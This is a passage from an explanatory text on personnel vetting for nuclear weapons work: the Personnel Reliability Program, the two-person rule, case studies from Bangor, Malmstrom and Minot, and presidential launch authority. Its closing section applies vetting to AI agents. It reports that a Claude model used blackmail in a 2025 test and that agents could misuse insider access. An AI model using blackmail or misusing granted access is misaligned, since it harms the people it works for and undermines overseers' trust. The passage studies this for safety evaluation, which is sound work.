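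Vetting can reveal to a president an aide's debts, foreign investments and undeclared contacts, such as the foreign ties that worried the specialists in Kushner's case. A clean report does not prove that an aide, or anyone else, is loyal.

Two changes would preserve the President's power. First, temporary access would depend on a completed questionnaire and end automatically on a fixed date unless an official renewed it in writing. Second, the White House would send the intelligence committees of Congress a confidential, signed record of every override, giving the specialists' objection and the reason for rejecting it. A president could still appoint Kushner or revoke Zaid's clearance. Kambli's three remedies all require someone outside the White House to know what happened, but in 2019 the committee that asked for the documents could not get them.

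## The Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear weapons

The Defense Department uses the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to check people whose jobs would let them damage or help launch a nuclear weapon, such as warhead technicians and missile officers. They first need a security clearance, which governs what information they may see. An officer who works near them, called the certifying official, then judges whether they are fit for nuclear duty, watches them from day to day and can take them off the job at once.

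The rules are in the Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which was last amended in May 2022 and was still current in July 2026, according to the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*. A shorter policy document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), defines reliability as a combination of integrity, trustworthiness, emotional stability, professional competence and loyalty to the United States. The certifying official therefore also has to judge competence, which clearance officials leave to others.

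### Critical and controlled positions

The manual divides nuclear jobs by access and technical knowledge. Access means the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, an important part of its delivery system or the codes that control it. Technical knowledge means enough skill to do harm in a way that normal monitoring would miss.

| Position | What the job allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access with technical knowledge, a part in launching a weapon, or control of its codes | Submarine commanders, bomber pilots, missile crews, technicians who modify warheads |
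| Controlled | Access without technical knowledge, armed guard duty, or control of entry | Crane operators, transport pilots, convoy escorts, alarm monitors |
| Neither | No access | Clerks, cooks, backup guards posted outside the restricted area |

An electrician who repairs a light in a weapons bunker does not need certification if a certified person who could recognise tampering watches him throughout. Units must keep the number of PRP positions to a minimum and review the list every year. The certifying official also holds a PRP position, and a more senior reviewing official must screen and certify him before he can certify anyone else.

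### How a technician gets certified

Sam Nolan, a hypothetical Air Force sergeant, has trained for a critical position maintaining nuclear missiles. His certifying official first checks his clearance.

| | Critical position | Controlled position |
|---|---|---|
| Normal certification | Top Secret eligibility, investigated within the past five years | Secret eligibility or higher, investigated within the past five years |
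| Interim certification | Secret eligibility investigated within five years, or Top Secret within ten | Secret eligibility investigated within ten years |

Interim certification lets someone start work while a new investigation is under way. It is much stricter than an interim clearance, because the person must already have passed one full investigation and must complete every other part of the PRP screening. Supervisors and entrance guards are told who has only interim status, and two such people may not work as a pair.

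These rules assume that agencies repeat the background investigation every five years. DCSA stopped offering most reinvestigations in June 2026, and the manual contains no instructions for dating a clearance that continuous vetting has kept current.

Medical staff then screen Nolan's health records, including any mental health and dental records. A specially trained doctor or other clinician, termed the competent medical authority in the manual, decides which facts could affect Nolan's reliability and passes them to the certifying official. If the records are inadequate, the clinician examines him, and arranges a mental health consultation if there is reason for one. Nolan also takes a drug test.

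The certifying official reads Nolan's personnel file and interviews him in person, separately from any routine welcome briefing. The official explains that Nolan must report his own problems and those of other certified people. The official must also be satisfied that Nolan is dependable, alert and able to cope with emergencies, and that he has sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

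The manual does not define a positive attitude. One plausible purpose of requiring it is to find people who will carry out a lawful launch order and will never act without one. In 1973, while training as a missile launch officer, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Treating a question about an order's legitimacy as a sign of unreliability may teach officers to keep similar doubts to themselves.

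### Observation, suspension and removal

After certification, the official must observe Nolan often enough to judge his reliability. Reports from colleagues and from Nolan himself count as part of this observation. For people who work out of sight, the official has to find substitutes, such as extra interviews, drug tests, credit checks or calls to a reservist's civilian employer. The Department of the Air Force's version of the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), requires anyone who has been away for more than 60 days without such observation to have his records screened and sit another interview before he returns to nuclear duty.

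The official weighs what he learns against nine factors: personal conduct, emotional and mental disorders, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computers. Most of these also appear in the thirteen guidelines for clearances. The nine factors do not include the clearance guidelines on foreign influence, foreign preference and allegiance, although allegiance is among the qualities a candidate must have. PRP officials therefore rely mainly on the clearance investigation to judge loyalty. A spy like Ana Montes, who was healthy, sober, punctual and admired, would probably have passed the rest of the screening.

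If Nolan's official has doubts about him, the official can suspend him for up to three months and extend the suspension three months at a time, up to a year. Suspension does not start a formal case for removal. Some events require suspension, including any alcohol-related incident and any suspected suicidal behaviour. Dana Keller, the cleared radar engineer, would probably keep her clearance after one arrest for drunk driving, but if she held a PRP position she would lose her nuclear duties at least until her official had looked into the arrest.

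Decertification is the formal removal of someone who no longer meets the standards. The certifying official must give the person written reasons within 15 working days, and the reviewing official then has another 15 to approve or reject the decision. Six conditions make removal mandatory:

- dropping out of, or failing, treatment for an alcohol use disorder;
- selling, making or trafficking illegal drugs, including cannabis;
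- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks, such as LSD;
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder;
- losing the security clearance;
- losing the certifying official's confidence.

The last condition makes the official's judgement a mandatory ground for removal, so the official can remove someone without a diagnosis, conviction or failed test. The program treats past cannabis use much more leniently than LSD use, and a recruit who smoked cannabis before joining may still qualify.

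A decertified person can return to the program if the reason for decertification no longer exists and the head of the service or agency approves, but must then repeat the full screening. Someone removed for an alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation.

### How this differs from a clearance

The manual calls the PRP "the commander's program", and the commander alone is responsible for his people's fitness for duty. A certifying official sees the person at work and can notice that a careful technician has become careless, whereas a clearance adjudicator usually reads a file about someone she has never met. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) reports that by the end of the 1980s the certifying official could also disqualify someone for strange behaviour without a doctor's agreement.

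Unlike a clearance adjudicator, a commander also needs enough people to do the work, which gives him a reason to overlook problems. Herbert Abrams, a doctor at Stanford University who studied the program, warned that short-staffed officers might use unstable people for brief tasks, and that strict drug enforcement could leave them with fewer workers and lower morale.

Medical fitness counts for much more in the PRP than in a clearance decision. In the Defense Department's figures for 2012 to 2020, adjudicators almost never denied clearance eligibility on psychological grounds alone. Between 1975 and 1990, PRP officials removed 13,413 people for mental, physical or character traits, or about one certified person in 120 each year. The periods and categories differ, but the gap is too large for those differences alone to explain.

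Removal is also supposed to carry no blame. The Department of Defense (1993) stated in a directive that removal is neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline, and the 2016 policy document repeats this almost word for word. A person unfit for nuclear duty may be suitable for another job.

This principle has a practical purpose. In the earlier formula, p > C / (C + H), C was the damage done by acting against someone who would have caused no harm. If wrongly removing Nolan means only a few weeks of retraining, the commander can act on a fairly weak warning. If it ends Nolan's career, a decent commander will wait for stronger evidence, which is unwise in a missile field because H is so large. The formula leaves out the risk his replacement brings. Removing Nolan improves safety only if he has become riskier than that person.

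### The Energy Department's program

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (10 CFR Part 712) covers people who assemble and dismantle warheads, those with access to weapon-sized quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium, and some others. The department created it in 2004 by merging two older programs. Everyone in it needs a Q authorisation, the department's equivalent of a Top Secret clearance.

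| | Security clearance | Defense Department PRP | Energy Department program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An adjudicator working from a file | An officer who observes the person at work | A senior site official, with advice from supervisors, doctors and security staff |
| Medical check | Only if a condition raises a concern | A review of health records, with an examination if they are inadequate | A yearly medical assessment, with a psychologist's interview and periodic written tests |
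| Drug and alcohol tests | Not part of the investigation | Drug tests, as often as each service decides | Random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year |
| Past use of hallucinogens | Weighed with other facts | Use at any time can bar a person permanently | Bars a person for five years, or longer if flashbacks follow |
| Challenging a removal | A hearing for contractors, a written reply and appeal panel for government staff | Review by a senior officer, under procedures each service sets | A hearing before an administrative judge |

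Abrams recommended in 1991 that the Defense Department have a physician examine every candidate and use standard psychological tests. The Energy Department now does both, while the PRP still starts with a review of records. The Energy Department's program also gives workers a stronger right to challenge their removal. The PRP's weaker right is reasonable for a soldier whom the service can move to another unit. It is harder to justify for a contractor's employee, who may have no other post to go to and who would get a hearing, because of the *Greene* case, if the dispute were about her clearance.

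When Abrams wrote, France gave its nuclear forces a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year, while Britain relied on the ordinary medical standards for military service. He found little public information on screening in the Soviet Union, where Russians held most of the sensitive posts. The United States requires NATO countries whose forces have access to American nuclear weapons to run an equivalent program.

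### How many people the program removes

Abrams obtained annual figures from the Defense Department for 1975 to 1990, a period in which the program shrank by almost half.

| Year | Certified | Decertified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1979 | 119,198 | 5,712 | 4.8% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
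| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The number of certified people fell because the military had fewer weapons and storage sites and replaced some guards with alarms. Abrams attributed the lower removal rate mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces adopted in 1981. He found no evidence that supervision had become laxer. The survey figures he compares support his explanation, although they cover different groups. In 1980, 27 per cent of all service members surveyed had used drugs in the previous month. In 1985, the figure was about 14 per cent among those aged 18 to 25, the group that had used drugs most, so the fall across all ages was probably larger.

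| Reason for removal, 1975–90 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The removals listed by reason and the yearly removals both add up to 66,133, so the article's printed total of 66,503 appears to be a mistake.

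The problems that make people unreliable are much easier to screen for than spying because they are more common. If 3 people in 100 had a serious problem, roughly one in seven of those flagged by a test as accurate as the polygraph at its sensitive threshold would have one, compared with one in 200 when only one person in 1,000 is a spy. A urine test for drugs is also far more accurate than a polygraph, and supervisors can see drunkenness and negligence. The program therefore has a realistic chance of catching unreliable people, but there is little reason to expect it to catch disloyal ones.

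The services must still report to the Pentagon every February how many people are certified, how many were removed and why. There seems to be no comparable public series for recent years, so it is hard to tell whether the removal rate has kept falling. The reporting categories have also changed. The current manual lists poor attitude under emotional, mental and personality disorders, and the reporting form has no separate line for it, so new figures could combine people removed for poor attitude with people who were seriously ill.

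### Do 1,900 removals mean 1,900 unstable people?

The 1990 figure is the number of people removed over a whole year, so it does not support Abrams's conclusion that there were on average "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" in the nuclear forces at any one time. The number present on a given day also depends on how long each person served with the problem before being removed. If R people are removed each year, and each has had the problem for an average of W years, about R × W of them are at work at any moment.

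| Average time before removal | All 1,900 removals | Psychiatric or behavioural removals only (27%) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 160 | 40 |
| Three months | 475 | 130 |
| One year | 1,900 | 510 |
| Two years | 3,800 | 1,030 |

Abrams's figure is therefore right only if the average person served for a year before removal, for which he gave no evidence, and if everyone removed was unstable. But officials removed some people for poor attitude or a single offence, and must have mistakenly removed others out of caution.

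The true number could still have been higher than 1,900, because these calculations leave out everyone whose problem officials never discovered. If a lax commander removed nobody, the unit would appear to have no unreliable people. Abrams's broader conclusion, that some unreliable people stay in nuclear jobs despite screening, doesn't depend on these calculations, because four cases in Washington State had just demonstrated it.

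### Bangor, 1989 and 1990

On 14 January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself while on guard in a tower at the weapons facility of the Bangor submarine base, near Seattle. The base then had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and 1,024 certified people. For several weeks before the shooting, Jelly had talked of suicide, stuck a needle and thread into his arms, and said that he was a soldier who had died in Vietnam and been reborn. People around him knew, but nobody reported it. According to Abrams, a report would have led to his removal from the program.

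In July Tommy Metcalf, a technician on the submarine *Alaska* whose job included helping to fire its missiles, suffocated an elderly couple after answering their advertisement. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found nothing wrong with his screening. In August police arrested William Pawlyk, a reserve commander who had served on a nuclear submarine, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death. His link to the base was weaker because by then he led a reserve unit in Portland, Oregon.

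On 15 January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on the submarine *Michigan* with the same kind of job as Metcalf, shot and killed two crewmates. He then killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, wounded her brother, and shot himself in a motel. A lawyer for his family disputed this account and claimed that Drizpaul had been murdered. Navy investigators found that Drizpaul was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but that none of this had reached his superiors. Admiral Charles Larson, who led American forces in the Pacific, called it a "significant lapse in security".

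The killings do not show that the program attracted or admitted unusually violent people. At the national murder rate of the time, about nine per 100,000, a group the size of the 1989 program would commit about seven murders a year. Screening should have reduced that number, but most certified people were young men, who kill more often than average. The stronger evidence of a problem with the program is that in two of the four cases, colleagues saw striking warning signs and kept quiet, as members of Jack Teixeira's unit would do three decades later. Metcalf's case is in one way more troubling, because there may have been nothing to report.

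The base commander and the chief of naval operations ordered reviews after the Drizpaul case. Abrams expected improvements but doubted they would be fundamental.

### Drugs in the missile force

Drug cases returned to the nuclear force in the 2010s despite three decades of drug testing. An Air Force drug inquiry that became public in January 2014 covered officers at several bases, including some missile launch officers. Messages on the officers' phones led investigators to exam cheating at a missile base in Montana.

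A larger case involved guards at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, whose wing operates about a third of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen there after an investigation that began in 2016, and that courts-martial had convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. Prosecutors did not accuse them of taking it on duty, but one airman admitted that he could not have responded to an emergency recall while on the drug.

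Investigators uncovered the group after one member slipped up on social media. The routine drug test could not have caught the LSD, because the Pentagon had dropped it from the test in 2006 after very few samples came back positive. The manual permanently barred anyone who had ever used a drug that can cause flashbacks, but the routine test did not cover LSD, the best-known of them. Few positive results may show that few people take a drug, but once testing for it stops, people who want to use drugs have a reason to choose that one.

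Tests for other drugs also miss many users. The Air Force now requires all certified military personnel to be tested at least once each calendar year. A urine test can detect cocaine for roughly three days, so a test on a random day has less than one chance in 100 of catching someone who used it once that year. Someone who uses it every weekend has about a 43 per cent chance of being caught by a single test and about 67 per cent by two. Yearly tests are reasonably good at finding regular users and discouraging others, but occasional users are mostly discovered through colleagues or their own carelessness.

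### Simpler rules and separate standards for guards

In 2014, after the cheating scandal, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered reviews of the nuclear forces. The reviews reported complaints that inspections and paperwork had displaced commanders' judgement in the PRP. Under the January 2015 manual, commanders make the decisions and the services may not add requirements of their own. The Air Force revised its rules in 2024 to let officials decide more efficiently, and it asks commanders to contact headquarters if any rule prevents them from doing the mission or looking after their people.

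Simpler rules make sense when the old ones lead to complete files instead of good judgements. Inspectors can find a missing signature more easily than they can tell whether an officer knows his technicians well. The drawback is that two people with the same history may get different results at two bases if their commanders judge differently. Review by a second officer only partly corrects this.

The 2015 manual also lets each service write separate standards for the guards of nuclear weapons, provided the standards meet the department's basic requirements. The Department of the Air Force has done so, and its security forces are now covered by the rules for carrying weapons and using force. Those rules apply the same nine essential elements, such as a clearance, a medical evaluation, an interview and continuing observation, with different paperwork. Everyone else remains in the PRP. Guards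 already have to be fit to carry a weapon, so the change spares commanders from running two overlapping checks on them. The F.E. Warren case is a reason to watch how well the guards' version works, but no figures for comparing it with the PRP seem to be public.

### Whether strict rules keep people from seeking help

Critics argue that the program discourages people from getting treatment. Members must tell their unit about any treatment, on or off the base, that may affect their reliability, including an online appointment with a therapist. They must also tell medical staff that they are in the program before being treated. If a doctor prescribes a sedative or a psychiatric drug that could impair a member's decisions, the member's certifying official must be notified immediately. The Defense Department's general policy on mental health care protects most service members' privacy unless there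 is a specific reason to inform their commander, but being in the program is one of the listed reasons.

Nolan therefore has something to lose by seeing a therapist for depression, and may lose nothing by hiding it if he still does his work well. If he hides it, he is more dangerous than a colleague who is being treated. He could lose his certification if someone found out, since failing to report itself counts against his reliability, but this deters him only if he expects to be discovered. No published study seems to have measured how many PRP members avoid care.

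The military responds that seeking help does not mean losing the job. The clinician reports only information relevant to reliability, a suspension can end after a few weeks, and under the manual, having a condition under control counts in the person's favour. The Air Force tells officials not to remove people simply to avoid risk. If a victim of sexual assault reports it confidentially, a special protection allows the clinician to recommend suspension to the certifying official without revealing the assault.

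These provisions answer part of the criticism, but the rest of the unit still sees that Nolan has stopped working on missiles and has to cover his shifts. If officials decertify him, the decision goes on his permanent record, and he loses the work he trained for even though nobody regards decertification as a punishment. Telling people that treatment is safe will persuade few unless they can see that others have returned to duty afterward.

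The department could supply that evidence by publishing how many people got help, stepped aside and returned to duty, and how long they were away. Nolan could then see what he risks by making an appointment. The department's yearly report form leaves these people out because it records the number of people removed and reinstated, but not suspensions.

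## The two-person rule

The Personnel Reliability Program does not screen out every unreliable person, so the armed forces also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present during any operation on a weapon, and each must be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. A dangerous person who has passed every check can then misuse a weapon only if the other person cooperates or fails to notice.

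### What a partner must be able to do

The U.S. Air Force's nuclear safety instruction, *DAFI 91-101* (2020), requires a commander to authorise each member of the pair and a supervisor to confirm that each member is qualified. Each member must hold a reliability certification, have completed nuclear safety training, know the task's safety and security requirements, be assigned to the task, and be able to "promptly detect" an incorrect or unauthorised act.

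The last condition rules out most bystanders. When Sam Nolan, the missile technician, replaces a part, a guard with a perfect record can't be his partner unless the guard knows how the job should be done.

Airlines tried a version of the two-person rule in which the second person often couldn't recognise a dangerous action. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot left. An attendant could have opened the door for the captain, but few would have recognised a dangerous autopilot setting. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017.

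The Air Force calls a place where nobody may be alone a no-lone zone. It marks these zones at their inner entrances and never on the outside, where strangers could learn from a sign what the building holds. A violation occurs when a lone person could have tampered with a weapon, whether or not he did, and everyone who notices must report it. A team member may briefly drop out of sight if the task makes constant watching unsafe or impossible. The guard at the entrance can't count as the partner of someone inside, and an unqualified visitor needs two escorts. Commanders may set the rule aside in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon, but a war exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

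The instruction also bars anyone with the Energy Department's Sigma 14 approval from teams with access to a nuclear weapon. That approval covers information on how someone might deliberately misuse a weapon, so a person who holds it might do harm in a way that an ordinary partner would not recognise.

### Launch crews and maintenance teams

The U.S. Air Force keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, and pairs of officers control them from underground launch centres. Its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which apply even in war, require both officers to confirm that an order is authentic before either sends a command. They compare a code in the order with one kept in a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. They then turn keys that are too far apart for one person to turn at the same time, as The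 President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

A launch normally also requires the agreement of a second centre, so four officers must agree. At least two centres must be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. A command from only one centre takes effect after a delay of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other crews time to cancel it. Any crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start blocking it immediately.

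One of the two officers may sleep on duty, while locks and numbered seals provide some of the protection he would provide if awake. A two-person team fits the seals to the launch panels and other equipment, and a team inspects them at every crew change. A seal can't stop anyone from opening a panel, but a broken one shows that someone may have done so. Both officers must be awake when the authentication codes are out of their locked container, when a seal is in doubt, or when any visitor other than one of a few certified commanders is present.

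Locks matter because both partners can be tired at once. In July 2008, members of a missile crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep when they were supposed to be watching a container of launch codes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the codes stayed secure because the containers were locked and only the crew knew the combinations.

The two-person rule depends more on attention in maintenance than in launch, because a technician can damage a missile if his partner doesn't notice, while an officer who wants to launch without orders needs his partner's active help. In May 2014 a maintenance team at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming was troubleshooting a faulty Minuteman when its chief mistakenly took a step that was not in the technical instructions. The two airmen with him did not prevent the mistake, and the U.S. Air Force put the damage at $1.8 million. It decertified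 and retrained all three, then returned them to duty.

### Codes from outside

A permissive action link is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that keeps it locked until someone enters the right code. The two-person rule does not protect against both people conspiring, but the device can still stop them from arming the weapon if people elsewhere hold the code. It is less useful against theft or damage.

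In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Officials worried that an allied government might take control of the weapons or that Soviet troops might overrun them. There was also concern about American commanders. A subordinate of General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, later recalled that Power could have launched the force himself under certain conditions.

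Many officers resisted the locks because a lost code or a faulty device could disable a weapon in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros, and that launch checklists had crews confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, but this remains in dispute. A code that every crew knows would protect the missiles from outsiders but not from their own crews.

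Later versions of the device have longer codes and lock the weapon after several wrong attempts. Submarine missiles were the last to get comparable protection, in the late 1990s. A submarine's crew now learns the combination to a safe holding a key needed for launch only when it receives the launch order. The Air Force also bars any individual, courier team or installation team from having enough codes to enable or launch a missile.

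### Why pairing needs vetting

The two-person rule works only if each partner would object to the other's misconduct. Two dishonest partners could collude, so the Air Force must vet both before it can rely on either to watch the other. Pairing in turn makes up for some of what vetting misses.

The Department of Defense's ban on pairing two people who have only interim certification follows from this. Suppose one person in 10,000 with full certification would misuse a weapon, and one in 1,000 with interim certification. If partners' intentions are unrelated, the chance that both members of a pair would do so is:

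| Pair | Chance that both would misuse a weapon |
|---|---|
| Full and full | 1 in 100 million |
| Full and interim | 1 in 10 million |
| Interim and interim | 1 in 1 million |

The Air Force also forbids a pilot with interim certification to fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, since he would have no partner.

Trust between partners can weaken the rule. The colleagues who gave Edward Snowden their credentials apparently did not suspect him of stealing. A careful officer who tells a friend his half of a combination removes the safeguard as completely as a disloyal officer would.

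### The arithmetic of a pair

If each certified person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing a weapon, and partners are independent, the chance that both would do so is 1 in 100 million. For the four officers needed for a normal launch, the same calculation gives 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is implausibly low.

Partners are never fully independent. They serve under the same commander and may share a grievance, and one may recruit the other. Suppose that a share b of each person's risk comes from a common cause, one that would affect both at once. The chance that both would misuse the weapon is then about

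bp + ((1 − b)p)².

If b is 1 per cent, the risk from a common cause (the first term) is 1 in a million, about a hundred times the risk from coincidence (the second term), which is about 1 in 100 million. Engineers use the same kind of formula for backup pumps, which can fail together if they share a power supply.

| Share of risk from a common cause (b) | Chance that both would misuse the weapon, with p at 1 in 10,000 |
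|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All of it | 1 in 10,000 |

The two terms are about equal when b equals p, so p² alone is a fair estimate only if less than about one part in 10,000 of the risk is shared. Nobody could show that the shared part is that small.

Adding a third person barely helps against a cause that affects everyone in the room. With b at 1 per cent, it lowers the total risk by about 1 per cent. Cutting p to a tenth through better vetting would lower the risk tenfold, and so would cutting b to a tenth. Commanders can reduce b by pairing people from different units and changing the pairs often, which is probably easier than finding a much better way to predict betrayal.

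The formula assumes that an honest partner always notices. This is reasonable for launch crews, where the partner has to turn a key, but not for maintenance. If an honest partner misses one wrong act in 20, the chance that a pair includes one dangerous person whose act the other misses is about 2 × 0.0001 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000. With b at 1 per cent, that is ten times the risk from the common cause.

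These inputs are invented, because nobody knows p or b for real crews. But two episodes show how people assigned to check one another can fail together.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

Missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders wanted perfect scores and sometimes used the results alone to decide which officers to promote.

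The Air Force's drug inquiry exposed cheating on these tests. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), there was evidence of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Four junior officers, whom PBS calls the "librarians", were at the centre of the cheating, and three of them were also under investigation for drugs. The inquiry eventually covered 100 of the base's roughly 200 missile officers. By the time of the main report, investigators had confirmed 79 cases. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 74 officers had sent, received or asked for answers, and five had known and said nothing.

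Nobody seems to have reported it in two years. Air Force Global Strike Command said in January 2014 that none of the first 34 officers identified had told their leaders. If each of the 79 officers had even a 5 per cent chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that all would stay silent was 0.95⁷⁹, or less than 2 per cent, so their silence almost certainly had a shared cause.

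The final investigation report found that leaders pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that helped crew members who might fall short, according to the Observer-Reporter. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led Global Strike Command, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. Many of them may have seen sharing answers as helping a friend.

The cheating at Malmstrom is weak evidence about p, because an officer who covered for a friend's cheating might still have stopped him from tampering with a missile. It is better evidence about whether colleagues report one another, which the reliability program depends on. If the Air Force had paired the 200 officers at random, both members of about one crew in six would have been on the list of 79. The cheating also made it less certain that partners could detect each other's errors, because the tests were supposed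 to show what each officer knew.

Wilson thought the cheating would probably not have happened without the four officers at its centre. Reporters at the briefing doubted that a problem he called systemic was confined to one base. The Air Force had asked every missile officer at its other bases whether they knew of any cheating, and all said no. It does not seem to have searched their phones. The cheating at Malmstrom happened even though officers there had a standing duty to report it, so the denials from the other bases are not very reassuring.

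### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six cruise missiles under each wing. Six of the twelve missiles carried nuclear warheads, but the crews handling them believed that none did.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the Pentagon, reconstructs what happened. Staff at Minot had changed which missiles were to go, but the documents for the day's work still listed the original ones, and nobody had removed the warheads from six of those. Four groups should then have caught the mistake:

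- The crew that opened the storage facility did not properly check the missiles, a task that should have taken about 45 minutes.
- The convoy crew began hitching up the trailer while that first check was still going on.
- The crew chief at the aircraft accepted the load without following the procedure for checking it.
- The aircrew also failed to follow the procedure before taking off.

If each group had independently missed such a mistake one time in 100, all four would have missed it one time in 100 million. But the groups shared several causes of failure. Each later group could assume that an earlier one had looked. Some crews elsewhere in the bomber force told the board that they did not take "verify" to mean a physical check. Minot had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring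 crews to compare serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, though it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. Inspectors had not noticed how far the routine had departed from the rules.

Nobody at Minot seems to have acted disloyally, and several people were present at every stage. They thought the missiles were harmless, so they did not treat them as nuclear weapons.

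A convoy crew at Barksdale found the warheads by following the proper procedure and looking at the missiles. These airmen had no more reason for suspicion than the crews at Minot. The board recommended restoring the signed handovers and storing nuclear weapons apart from missiles without warheads. An airman has to look at a missile to copy its serial number for a signed handover, so each group's check depends less on the last one.

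### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Harold Hering, a trainee launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Hering had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and won the Distinguished Flying Cross.

Hering received no answer that satisfied him and asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him. At a board of inquiry, the Air Force argued that a launch officer has no need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he left the service in 1975.

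General Russell Dougherty, a senior commander, later said that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the keys. Hering denied this and said that he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience if nobody explained the checks on the president. If Dougherty was right, the Air Force had a fair reason to remove him from launch duty. An officer in an underground centre has little evidence for judging a war, and missiles deter less if each crew might decide for itself whether to launch. If Hering was right, he lost his career for asking about safeguards elsewhere in the system, which an officer can do without refusing any order.

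He had also found a real gap. The crew's checks show that an order came through the proper channel, but not whether the president is sober, well informed or acting within the law. The two-person rule applies to the crews, but nobody has to agree with the president before he orders a launch.

People between the president and the crews might still intervene. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in Nixon's last months, reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out an unusual order from the White House, though he had no clear legal power to impose such a check. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led the nuclear forces, told senators that officers could refuse an unlawful order, but said he didn't know what would happen after a refusal.

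The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, and a second official might be dead or out of reach. This argument is strong when an attack is under way but much weaker when the United States would strike first, since there would usually be time to consult someone. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed in 2018 that the defence secretary certify that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal.

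How much a second signature would help depends on who gives it. A president appoints both of those officials and can dismiss them, so their judgement is not independent of his, and a president in a disturbed state might replace one who refused. A president cannot dismiss the vice president, who would therefore be a more independent choice.

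## Judging the motives of an AI system

Clearances, nuclear certification and two-person crews all depend on a judgement about people, and companies now have to make a similar judgement about software. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also work as an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself using email, code editors and a company's files. This gives the agent an insider's access, so developers try to find out before release how likely a model is to misuse that access.

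Nobody knows whether AI systems have motives in the human sense. For vetting, a motive can simply mean a lasting tendency that explains what a model does across many situations, including those in which nobody seems to be checking.

### What stands in for the background file

The adjudicator who cleared Dana Keller, the radar engineer, relied on a past that other people could confirm, traits that tend to last, answers given under threat of prosecution, and the fact that the person she cleared would be the same person who did the job.

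Keller's past is a good guide to future conduct because employers, courts and neighbours saw it. A developer has a fuller record of a model's training than any investigator has of a person's life, but outsiders can rarely check that record, and it does not show what the model learned. In 2025 Anthropic found that one of its Claude models used blackmail in a test. Its researchers had the whole training record but still had three rival explanations, and they had to train new versions of the model to choose among them (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). They concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the model for working with tools. Incidents after a model is in use are more like an arrest record because strangers may witness them, and an adjudicator can infer future conduct from them fairly well.

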